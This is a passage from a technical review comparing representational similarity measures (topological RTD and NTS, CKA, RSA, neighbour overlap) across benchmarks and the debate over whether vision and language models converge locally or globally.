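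The published tests seldom show this loss. In the test with concentric rings, RTD-lite matched full RTD's rank correlation of 0.8. Tulchinskii and colleagues also tracked how the layers of four graph networks approached their final state during training. The two scores behaved alike except in GraphSAGE, where the researchers attribute the difference to the missing loop bars.

Training autoencoders gives another comparison. Both papers added a topological penalty to the training objective, then correlated the distances between inputs before and after compression:

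| Data | Full RTD | RTD-lite |
|---|---|---|
| Nested spheres, compressed to two dimensions (Tulchinskii and colleagues) | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Clothing pictures (Tulchinskii and colleagues) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Clothing pictures (Wang and Hu) | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| COIL-20 objects (Tulchinskii and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| COIL-20 objects (Wang and Hu) | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Full RTD did better in four of the five rows, but that doesn't show that preserving loops was the reason. The nested spheres have 100 dimensions, and any loop on such a sphere can shrink to a point, so they have no loops to preserve. The additional bars may instead help because they constrain more distances.

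COIL-20 would be a fairer test, because it consists of photographs of 20 objects, each turned through a full circle, so the photographs of one object should form a loop. But the two papers disagree about which penalty is better on this dataset. A correlation between distances is also a poor way to check for loops.

SRTD-lite did slightly better than RTD-lite in Wang and Hu's experiments, with correlations of 0.93 on the objects and 0.94 on the clothing. Training on the clothing pictures took 20 minutes with SRTD-lite, 58 minutes with full SRTD, and two hours with full RTD. NTS can't be used as a penalty, because ranks don't change smoothly as the distances change.

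### What topology adds

Topology's clearest addition is information about loops, because a long loop bar can identify a change like the cut in the ring. This benefit comes from reading the barcode, not the summed score.

Merge order adds less. It shows which groups join first, but like neighbour overlap, it doesn't change if a distant cluster moves still farther away.

The tree contains some information that neighbour lists lack at every k. Suppose a is at (0, 0), b is at (0, 1), c is at (10, 0), and d moves from (10.02, 1) to (9.98, 1). Each point still ranks the other three in the same order, so neighbour overlap is 1 for any k. But the shortest link between the pairs {a, b} and {c, d} changes from a–c to b–d. Skeleton overlap drops to 2/3 and NTS-E to 0.8, while NTS-M stays at 1.

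The example confirms Wang and Hu's claim that NTS-M can be perfect when NTS-E is not. Their own counterexample mistakenly has inputs 3 and 4 connecting at 10 instead of 8. The four points also show a weakness of counting tree links, since moving one point by 0.04 replaced one of the tree's three links.

Topology captures something the other measures miss, but mainly through loops and through individual bars that can be traced to particular inputs. As single numbers, the tree measures add little to the older families. On the nine points, each tree measure ranks Y and Z in the same order as either RSA or neighbour overlap.

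No topological score reflects all the distances. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 distances, and the tree uses 999 of them. Suppose ten inputs lie on a line with gaps of about 1, differing slightly so that there are no ties. In a second representation with nine dimensions, consecutive inputs keep the same gaps, but all other pairs are 1.01 apart. The distance between the first and last inputs falls from about 9 to 1.01, yet both representations have the same tree with the same link lengths. Skeleton overlap and both versions of NTS are therefore 1. Without rescaling, RTD-lite and SRTD-lite are 0, and so is full RTD, because no loop forms. But RSA is 0.60 and CKA is about 0.33.

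## Which measures detect known differences between networks

Moving points around in a cloud shows which changes a measure responds to, but not which changes matter in trained networks. To find that out, researchers need independent information about the networks, which can come from their behaviour or their training. If two networks classify the same images differently, their representations probably differ too. Networks trained on correct labels should also differ from networks trained on random ones.

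Networks can behave identically even when their representations differ in geometry. In the nine-point example, output layers fitted to X, Y and Z could each sort all nine inputs into A, B and C without error, so the three networks would make the same predictions. A measure that scored them as identical would do well in a test based on predictions, even though it had missed both the shuffle and the swap. Doing well in such a test is a good reason to use a measure for finding networks that behave differently, but it doesn't show that the measure describes neighbourhoods or distances more accurately.

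### Six tests of 24 measures

The benchmark *ReSi* uses both sources. Its six tests ask whether

- networks with a larger gap in accuracy have less similar representations;
- networks that give different answers more often have less similar representations;
- a measure can separate networks by how many of their training labels were random;
- it can separate networks by how far they relied on a shortcut, such as a coloured dot in each training image that gives away the class;
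- it can separate networks by how heavily their training data were distorted, for example with noise;
- layers that are further apart in a network get lower similarity scores.

The first two tests compare ten networks that differ only in their random seed. The next three compare groups of five networks, and a measure succeeds if it scores two networks from the same group as more alike than two from different groups. All tests except the last use the final hidden layer.

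The 24 measures include CKA, RSA, Jaccard overlap with k = 10, and RTD on samples of 500 inputs. The benchmark applies them to 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (such as papers linked by citations).

No measure ranked first in all three areas. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard overlap was best for vision, and neighbour measures also did well on graphs. RSA did not stand out in any area, and the topological measures generally ranked below the neighbour and all-pairs measures.

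RTD was also slow. On BERT, a comparison took on average 287 seconds with RTD, 1.7 with Jaccard overlap and 0.1 with CKA, although the timings come from a mix of machines.

### Predicting when networks disagree

Networks that differ only in their seed usually behave much alike, so the second test checks whether a measure can detect small differences. *ReSi* measures these differences in two ways, by how often two networks choose different classes and by how far apart their class probabilities are. The table shows the median rank correlation over 14 combinations of image classifier and dataset, followed by the number of positive correlations that were significant at the 5% level.

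| | Different classes | Different probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Jaccard, k = 10** | 0.26 (6 of 14) | 0.36 (10 of 14) |
| **CKA** | 0.15 (4 of 14) | 0.23 (7 of 14) |
| **RSA** | 0.07 (4 of 14) | 0.06 (4 of 14) |
| **RTD** | 0.10 (4 of 14) | 0.07 (3 of 14) |

Neighbour overlap does best here, but even its correlations are weak. The counts of significant results are also inflated, because the 45 pairs come from only ten networks and are not independent, with each network appearing in nine pairs.

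The results for ViT-L/32, a large vision transformer, on CIFAR-100 look very different from those for the other combinations of network and dataset. All four measures correlated at 0.79 or more with how often the networks chose different classes, and at 0.88 or more with the gap in accuracy. The ten copies of this network probably varied a lot in how well they had trained, which any reasonable measure would detect.

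The ranking of measures changes with the kind of data. To predict differences in output, the benchmark paper recommends Jaccard overlap for vision, RSA for graphs, and distance correlation for language. Distance correlation is closely related to CKA but centres the distances themselves.

### Why RTD once looked much better

In *Representation Topology Divergence*, Barannikov and colleagues had found a far closer link between RTD and predictions. They trained two image classifiers and compared the representation after each epoch (one pass through the training data) with the final one. They also distorted the input images by increasing amounts, and retrained a CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10. In each experiment, they measured how strongly RTD and 1 − CKA each correlated with the share of images on which the predictions differed, adjusted for accuracy.

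| Experiment | RTD | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Training, VGG-11 | 0.976 | 0.818 |
| Training, ResNet-20 | 0.971 | 0.924 |
| Noise | 0.966 | 0.927 |
| Blur | 0.982 | 0.913 |
| Removing colour | 0.990 | 0.928 |
| Changing hue | 0.978 | 0.927 |
| Retraining, CIFAR-100 images | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Retraining, CIFAR-10 images | 0.91 | 0.89 |

RTD reaches 0.97 here but a median of only 0.10 in the later benchmark, most likely because these experiments change one thing steadily. As training goes on, both the representation and the predictions approach their final state, so any measure that falls steadily will correlate strongly with disagreement, as CKA also does. RTD followed the disagreement curve more closely than CKA, which is useful for monitoring a training run, but this doesn't show that RTD can be used to identify which two of ten finished networks disagree most.

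Barannikov and colleagues also compared two kinds of ensemble (groups of networks whose predictions are combined). The first consisted of four networks trained from separate random starts. The second used a faster method known to produce less varied members. Compared with the first, the second had 34% lower disagreement, 32% lower RTD, and 65% lower 1 − CKA. They concluded that RTD measures diversity on the same scale as disagreement.

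This is weak evidence, because two kinds of ensemble allow only one comparison and all three measures rank them the same way. The percentages also depend on the scale used. The square root of 1 − CKA is an equally valid measure of difference, and it falls by 41%.

### Detecting how a network was trained

For the three tests that use groups, *ReSi* ranks all pairs of networks by similarity and calculates the area under the precision–recall curve. The area is 1 if every pair from the same group ranks above every pair from different groups. With three groups, a measure that gives all pairs the same score gets about 0.17.

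The shortcut test hardly distinguishes the families. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, CKA, RSA, Jaccard overlap and RTD all scored at least 0.98 for each of five convolutional networks (three ResNets and two VGGs). The other two tests separate them more. These are the averages for the same five architectures:

| | Noisy training images, CIFAR-100 | Noisy training images, ImageNet-100 | Random labels, CIFAR-100 |
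|---|---|---|---|
| **Jaccard, k = 10** | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| **CKA** | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| **RSA** | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| **RTD** | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

RTD ranks low overall, but on CIFAR-100 it is clearly the best of the four measures. This is the strongest result so far for a topological measure on trained networks, though it is less clear that topology is responsible.

In the noise test, a much simpler measure did almost as well as RTD. For each network, it averages the cosine similarity between each vector and the mean vector, then takes the difference between the two networks' averages. It scored 1.00 on four of the five architectures, although it ignores which vector belongs to which input. The noise evidently changed the overall spread of the points, which RTD can detect through the many short bars that mark mergers. On ImageNet-100, RTD fell from first place to last in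 the same test, for reasons that are still unclear.

The random-label test uses three groups of networks, trained on data in which none, half or three quarters of the labels were random. It assumes that two networks from the noisiest group should resemble each other, but networks that have memorised random labels may not place the same images close together.

Jaccard overlap scored 0.42 on ResNet-18. This is about the score that would result if pairs trained on correct labels ranked first and pairs from the noisiest group ranked last, below the mixed pairs. If so, the measure did distinguish the groups, and it scored low because the memorising networks also had little overlap with one another. Those networks may well differ from one another.

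A measure that subtracts one unscaled distance matrix from the other averaged 0.96 in this test, slightly more than RTD. Size was probably informative here too.

Rescaling can matter as much as the choice of measure. The benchmark includes Procrustes distance both with and without scaling each cloud to the same total size. For BERT networks trained on film reviews with correct or random labels, the area was 0.49 with scaling and 0.86 without, so scaling removed much of the evidence that distinguished the networks.

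### Putting layers in order

Each layer of a network transforms the output of the one before, so similarity should usually fall as layers get further apart. The next table gives the average rank correlation between layer distance and dissimilarity in *ReSi*. The vision columns cover seven architectures. The language columns cover BERT and ALBERT, a smaller variant, on two datasets. Results for the vector of the token that the classifier reads come first, followed by results for the average over all tokens.

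| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | Language, one token | Language, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jaccard, k = 10** | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| **CKA** | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| **RSA** | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| **RTD** | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.92 |

RTD again does best on CIFAR-100 and worst on ImageNet-100. In the language models, it nearly fails with one way of extracting the vectors and works well with the other. A poor RTD result on one set of vectors is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another, even within the same model.

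Wang and Hu ran a related test of their own measures, SRTD-lite and NTS, on their ten small image classifiers. Each network had eight layers, was trained on CIFAR-10 from a different random seed, and reached over 89% accuracy. They compared the networks layer by layer on 5,000 test images and averaged the results over all 45 pairs.

With CKA, RSA and both versions of NTS, similarity was highest between neighbouring layers and fell smoothly with distance. SRTD-lite did not show this pattern and could place the first layer closer to the eighth than the fourth layer was. Wang and Hu attribute this to its lack of a fixed range and its division by the 0.9 quantile. The division can't be the whole explanation, since RTD also uses it and ordered the CIFAR-100 layers better than CKA did. However, that test compared layers within one network, while Wang and Hu's compared layers across networks.

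NTS and SRTD-lite also showed a sharp break at the final pooling layer, where the network averages each feature over all positions in the image, but CKA and RSA did not. The architecture alone gives reason to expect a change there, so this result is evidence for the tree measures.

Wang and Hu's result comes from a single small architecture, and they did not try neighbour overlap, which might have shown the same break if pooling changes which images are closest. CKA sometimes detects changes late in a network. When Barannikov and colleagues compared blocks of layers in ResNet-20, both RTD and 1 − CKA showed a large change at the last block.

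### Recognising related language models

Researchers can also know a model's ancestry in advance. Wang and Hu compared 17 language models, several from the same families, on 1,000 question–answer pairs. For each pair, they took the last token's vector from the sixth layer.

CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs of models outside the Llama family, which left little room for a difference between related and unrelated models. NTS scores covered a wider range, which made the families easier to see. A narrow range can still separate families, though. If related models scored 0.95 and unrelated ones 0.85, CKA would rank every pair correctly. The comparison relies on heat maps, so it doesn't establish how often each measure would match a model to its own family.

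CKA seems to have misranked one pair of models. It gave a surprisingly low similarity score to the distilled DeepSeek model and its parent, the Qwen mathematics model, while NTS-E gave them a high one.

Wang and Hu also compared layers within each model. In four families (Qwen, InternLM, Baichuan and Llama), NTS produced similar patterns for models of the same family, but CKA did so consistently only for InternLM. They argue that further training can change the distances in a model while leaving the order in which clusters merge largely intact.

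That explanation is plausible, but two choices favoured NTS. They picked the sixth layer because it separated the models best. They also rescaled every unit to the same variance for NTS, and found that without this step the scores were unexpectedly low, especially for the Llama models. The paper describes the rescaling only for NTS. CKA is very sensitive to units with high variance, so rescaling might have helped it too, and a fair comparison would use the same vectors for both measures.

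SRTD-lite's results are another reason to doubt that topology explains NTS's success. SRTD-lite puts the DeepSeek model further from its parent (80) than two unrelated models are from each other (47). NTS gives the opposite result, although both measures start from minimum spanning trees. NTS's use of ranks, perhaps together with the rescaling, is therefore a likelier explanation. Running Spearman RSA and neighbour overlap on the same rescaled vectors would test this, because both use ranks without building a tree.

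## A test case: do vision and language models agree locally or globally?

Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether vision and language models are coming to represent the world in similar ways. They have mostly compared the same models on the same 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia. Their answers differ largely because they score the representations differently.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

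Huh and colleagues propose the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks with different objectives, training data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and sentences are shadows of the same events, and a network that learned enough from either would end up representing those events.

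They prove this for an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one image and one sentence. Each network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the inner product of two observations' vectors then equals a constant plus their pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. Two images occur together as often as the sentences for the same two events, so the two networks' inner products can differ only by a constant. That constant cancels when inner products are converted to distances, so the theory predicts that every distance, short or long, is the same in both networks.

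The evidence measures neighbour overlap at k = 10, a much weaker form of agreement. Language models that predict text better share more neighbours with vision models, but the highest overlap was only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score reflects poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

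They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They considered CKA too strict because it also compares unrelated inputs. With CKNNA, which restricts CKA to the k nearest neighbours, the trend was clear for small k and became less conclusive as k approached n, the total number of inputs. The original paper therefore already contained a hint that convergence might be local. Changing measures after a weak result is a reason for caution, but they report the change openly and their justification for it doesn't depend on the result.

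In one case study, Huh and colleagues examined whole layouts. They arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in images, and arranged 20 colour words by their distances in two language models. Both layouts resembled the arrangement of colours in human perception. This is weak evidence about photographs and captions in general, because it comes from so few points in such an orderly domain.

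### How width and depth raise a score

Gröger and colleagues argue that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned, such as the width of their layers.

For centred data, the top of the CKA fraction is the sum of the squared covariances between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other. Suppose the layers are unrelated and the units in each are uncorrelated, with variance 1. Each covariance is then zero on average, but its square averages 1/(n − 1). With d₁ units in one layer and d₂ in the other, the expected sum is

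d₁d₂/(n − 1).

When n is much larger than the widths, the denominator is about √(d₁d₂), so the chance level of CKA is about √(d₁d₂)/(n − 1), or roughly d/n for two layers of equal width. With 100 units in each layer and 1,024 inputs, unrelated representations have a CKA a little under 0.1. As the layers get wider, the denominator also grows, and the chance level approaches 1.

In a very wide layer with no dominant directions, the vectors of different inputs are nearly at right angles, so the large entries of the Gram matrix lie on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself. Any two such matrices look alike, so their CKA is high. The same thing happened to Gaussian CKA when the kernel was too narrow. CKA can be inflated even when the representations share some real similarity. Gröger and colleagues prove that two representations with a true CKA of 0.25 can have a measured CKA close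 to 1 if the layers are wide enough and n stays fixed.

Real layers don't spread their variance evenly, so the number of units can exaggerate the problem. Shi and colleagues give the exact average of linear CKA over all shuffles of the inputs:

√(P₁P₂)/(n − 1),

where P₁ and P₂ are the layers' participation ratios, which count how many directions effectively share the variance. For nine points on a line, P is 1 and the average is 1/8, so the CKA of 0.02 between X and Z is below chance. Two layers of several thousand units with participation ratios of 50 would have a chance level of only 0.05 at n = 1,024.

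Depth raises scores in another way. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model, so Huh and colleagues compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. For models with 12 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 384 scores, which will usually be above average even if the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected excess grows no faster than

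σ√(log M),

up to a constant factor, where M is the number of layer pairs and σ describes how widely chance scores scatter.

For neighbour overlap, this effect is small. At k = 10 and n = 1,024, the chance scores have a standard deviation of about 0.001. The highest of 384 independent scores would be about 0.003 above the chance level, and correlations between neighbouring layers reduce this excess further, so searching over layers can't explain an overlap of 0.16. For CKA, the search also covers layers with different chance levels, so the effects of width and depth reinforce each other.

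### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by putting unrelated data through the same procedure as the real data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle in all its layers. Each image now has the wrong caption, but the shape of each cloud is unchanged.
3. Recompute all the layer pairs and keep the highest score.
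4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 500 times.
5. Sort the 501 scores, including T, from lowest to highest. The 476th is the threshold c, which about 5% of the scores exceed.
6. Report (T − c)/(1 − c), or zero if T is below c.

Calibration leaves a perfect score at 1. A neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.015 becomes 0.147, while a CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 drops to 0.17. The p-value is the share of the 501 scores that are at least as high as T, so it can't be lower than 1/501, or about 0.002.

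The method works with any measure because it needs no formula for the chance level. In simulations with unrelated data, it found a similarity in no more than 5% of cases, as intended. It assumes that inputs are interchangeable, so data with groups, such as several frames from each video, need shuffles that account for the groups.

### The trend that weakened

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs. They correlated each measure with the language models' capability, before and after calibration:

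| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Cycle-kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

They therefore propose that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, since networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

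All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both the local and the global measures, so vision and language models agree to some extent at both scales. The dispute is about whether agreement increases with capability. A correlation of 0.45 isn't zero, but it is hard to interpret because the 204 pairs contain only 12 different language models.

The Procrustes figure comes from a smaller set of 48 pairs, the 12 language models each paired with four versions of DINOv2, because shuffling takes a lot of computation for that measure. On those pairs, linear CKA fell from 0.92 to 0.31, so the two measures changed similarly.

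RSA is missing from the table. Gröger and colleagues define it and test its chance level but don't report how it changes with capability. It would have been the most informative global measure to include, because its chance level stayed near zero at every width in their simulations. RSA leaves out the diagonal and subtracts the average distance, which removes the main source of the inflation. If its trend with capability also disappeared, width would be an unlikely explanation. If the trend survived, the case for purely local convergence would be much weaker.

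The row for unbiased CKA is puzzling. This version also removes the diagonal, and Shi and colleagues prove that its average over shuffles is zero. At n = 1,024, shuffled scores typically deviate from zero by only about 0.0014. Calibration should therefore subtract almost nothing, yet the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. When Shi and colleagues calibrated the same kind of score within four families of language models, its trend changed by at most 0.06. They measured the trend by rank correlation within each family, but that difference in method doesn't obviously explain why calibration had a large effect in one study and not in the other.

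The same contrast appeared with video. On 1,024 captioned videos, calibrated CKA showed no trend with capability, while neighbour overlap showed one only for the two largest of the four video models.

A later paper, *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), starts from the local result. It trains small transformers on artificial languages that share their higher-level grammar rules but differ in the lower-level ones, and measures similarity by how highly one representation ranks the nearest neighbours found in another. It uses a local measure because local measures support the Platonic hypothesis and global ones give it little support. That is a reasonable way to study the agreement that exists, but a measure chosen for this reason can't provide independent evidence that convergence is local.

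### Separating scale from distance values

You and colleagues object that the contrast between neighbour overlap and CKA mixes scale with the use of distance values. To change one thing at a time, they use four scores:

| | Identity only | Identity and distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | mKNN | Distance-aware mKNN |
| **Global** | Skeleton overlap | Distance-aware skeleton overlap |

Skeleton overlap is the share of links that two minimum spanning trees have in common. The distance-aware scores start from the same shared neighbours or links but give each one the weight

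w = exp( −|log d − log d′| / τ ),

where d and d′ are the distances between the two inputs in the two representations, each divided by the 0.9 quantile of its distance matrix. The weight equals the smaller distance divided by the larger, raised to the power 1/τ, so a small τ demands close agreement. If one distance is 10% larger than the other, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01.

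In the nine-point example, X and Y share all their neighbours at k = 2, so their plain overlap is 1. But the distance from A1 to A2 rises from 1 in X to 3 in Y, the distance from A1 to A3 falls from 3 to 1, and only the distance from A2 to A3 stays the same. The distance-aware overlap is therefore 0.56 at τ = 1 and falls to 0.33 as τ shrinks. X and Z keep an overlap of 1 at k = 1 for every τ, because the swap left all distances inside the clusters unchanged.

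You and colleagues used the same 204 pairs of models and the same calibration. Skeleton overlap generally rose with capability, as neighbour overlap did, and all pairs were significant on both. The two scores ranked the pairs almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.968. Demanding agreement on distances then lowered both scores by similar amounts:

| τ | Local score kept | Global score kept | Local pairs significant | Global pairs significant |
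|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 100% | 85.3% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 89.7% | 40.2% |

They conclude that vision and language models converge on which inputs are related, even at the global scale, but converge much less on the distances between inputs at either scale. The pattern was similar when they compared cosine similarities instead of distances, adjusted distances for the local shape of the cloud, or paired text with video.

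Weights below 1 must lower a score whatever the models have learned, so the falling percentages don't by themselves show that distances disagree more than identities do. When τ is very small, only pairs whose distances differ by a fraction of about τ or less contribute much. Making τ ten times smaller should therefore make the score roughly ten times smaller, and the local score falls by a factor of about 8.5 at each of the last two steps.

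### Does the trend survive stricter agreement?

You and colleagues recognise this problem, so they also test whether the scores still rise with model size. Within each family of models, they computed the rank correlation between size and calibrated score, which doesn't change if all scores shrink by the same factor. These are the averages:

| Trend with the size of | Scale | No distances | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
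|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Local | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language model | Global | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Vision model | Local | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision model | Global | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

All four declines from τ = 1 to τ = 0.0001 were significant in a test that shuffled the size labels within families. This is better evidence than the falling percentages, but noise could produce part of the decline. If two models share a tenth of their neighbours, they share about 1,000 of the 10,240 places on the neighbour lists. At τ = 0.0001 the average weight is about 0.0008, so the weights of all the shared neighbours add up to less than one. Which models score higher then depends on whether a few pairs of distances happen to match almost exactly, and this noise weakens the score's correlation with any variable,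 including model size.

The columns for moderate τ are more reliable, and they show different results for language and vision models. At τ = 0.1, where the shared neighbours still have substantial weight, the local trend with language-model size falls from 0.74 to 0.38, while the trend with vision-model size hardly changes. The claim that distances don't converge is therefore better supported for larger language models than for larger vision models.

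Noise could also explain the gap between 89.7% and 40.2% at the strictest setting. A spanning tree has 1,023 links, a tenth of the number of places on the neighbour lists, so the global score is based on far fewer shared pairs. The gap may be due more to the amount of data than to scale.

Even at moderate τ, a weight can be low either because the two models order the neighbours differently by distance or because all neighbours are closer together in one model, relative to the typical distance. In the data of Koepke and colleagues, for example, the similarities between nearest neighbours correspond to distances of about 0.63 in the vision model and 1 in the language model. If the two models' 0.9 quantiles were equal, a neighbour with those distances would have a weight of about 0.01 at τ = 0.1, even if both models spaced their neighbours in the same proportions. Correlating the distances over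 the shared neighbours would distinguish the two cases.

### Is the global half of the table global?

Links between nearest neighbours make up most of any spanning tree, so skeleton overlap may be mostly local. Shi and colleagues checked this on 136 of the vision–language pairs and found that about 88% of the links two trees shared were between nearest neighbours.

They then counted only the remaining links, which join separate groups of nearest neighbours. The trees shared more of these links than chance predicts in 93% of pairs at the middle layers and in all pairs at the last layers. This supports You and colleagues' claim that the agreement goes beyond nearest neighbours. But the overlap in these links showed no established trend with model size. In the BLOOMZ family of language models, its correlation with size at the last layer was 0.57, with an adjusted p-value of 0.23. The objection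 to Gröger and colleagues' comparison remains valid, but skeleton overlap doesn't show that large-scale structure converges.

Spearman RSA would be a better test, because it uses every pair of inputs but only the order of their distances. Unlike neighbour lists and spanning trees, it would still take that order into account at all scales.

### Can calibration itself remove a trend?

In their October 2026 reply, Shi and colleagues also question the other half of the contrast, the loss of the CKA trend. Calibration compares the best pair of layers with the best shuffled pair, which may involve different layers. The shuffled maximum tends to come from the layers with the highest participation ratios, because those have the highest chance level. A larger model with a few such layers therefore gets a higher threshold, even if other layers best match the vision model.

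If CKA rises from 0.50 for a small model to 0.55 for a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the calibrated score falls from 0.17 to 0.10. Calibration has reversed the raw trend, although the best-matching layers may be no less similar than before. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for all layers.

Shi and colleagues predicted the thresholds from each model's own representations and compared the trends within four families of language models:

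| Family | CKA trend before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend weakened or reversed in the three families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size and the chance level by only 0.006, so the trend remained. Shi and colleagues had wrongly predicted that it would weaken in Pythia too, but the result fits their explanation of when a trend should disappear.

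They also avoided the search over layers by comparing only the middle layers or only the last ones. When they did this with the data prepared as Huh and colleagues had prepared it, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

This is a serious objection to using the calibrated maximum to measure how much similarity grows. It doesn't invalidate the calibration as a test of whether two models agree more than they would by chance, which is what its guarantee covers. The explanation is also incomplete. Shi and colleagues expected that calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend still reversed, to −0.88. Two of the families have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

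### How stable is the local trend?

Neighbour overlap survives calibration, but its trend depends on how researchers prepare the vectors. Transformers often have a few units with extreme values, so Huh and colleagues cap the largest 5% of values before scaling each vector to length one. Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison of BLOOMZ models at the middle layer without the cap:

| | With the cap | Without the cap |
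|---|---|---|
| **CKA trend** | 0.70 | −1.00 |
| **mKNN trend** | 0.84 | −0.92 |

Both trends reversed. A few extreme units can therefore determine whether larger models appear more or less similar to vision models, even on the local measure. There are good reasons to cap extreme values, but a claim about convergence that holds only after capping is about the capped vectors, not the ones the network uses.

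The trend may also have stopped with newer models. The language models in these comparisons are mostly from 2022 and 2023, and when Koepke and colleagues reran the original test with more recent ones, neighbour overlap no longer rose clearly with language ability. They also suspect that the local agreement that survived calibration and the global agreement that seemed to vanish both reflect the same coarse overlap.

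### Why neighbours might agree when distances do not

Gröger and colleagues suggest that different training objectives give networks different distance scales but preserve the order of neighbours. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen, in a model with a finite set of inputs and a fixed table of how similar they are. Two learners see which inputs tend to occur together, but minimise different contrastive losses, which reward placing such inputs close together. With enough data, one learner recovers squared distances D, and the other recovers

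2(1 − exp(−D/2t)),

where t is a constant of the model. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.2 and 2 become 0.36 and 1.73, so a ratio of 10 shrinks to 4.8. The order of all distances is the same for both learners, and so are their neighbour lists and spanning trees, but CKA stays below 1 however much data they see. This also limits the original argument for the Platonic hypothesis, whose idealised learners agree on every distance because they all learn the same function of how often observations occur together.

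The learners needed a great deal of data to reach that agreement. In simulations with about 17 billion examples, 94 of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the order of all distances among eight inputs, but none did with 270 million examples.

Real networks don't seem to differ in this simple way. Shi and colleagues trained image networks with the two losses on 500,000 images, and all 64 pairs failed the test for agreement even on neighbours. They also looked for such a distortion in the 136 pairs of pretrained vision and language models. They first fitted one model's squared distances to the other's with a straight line, then allowed any curve that preserved their order. The curve explained a median of only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy. Most of what the straight line left unexplained therefore arose because the models ordered the distances differently, not because they scaled the same order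 differently.
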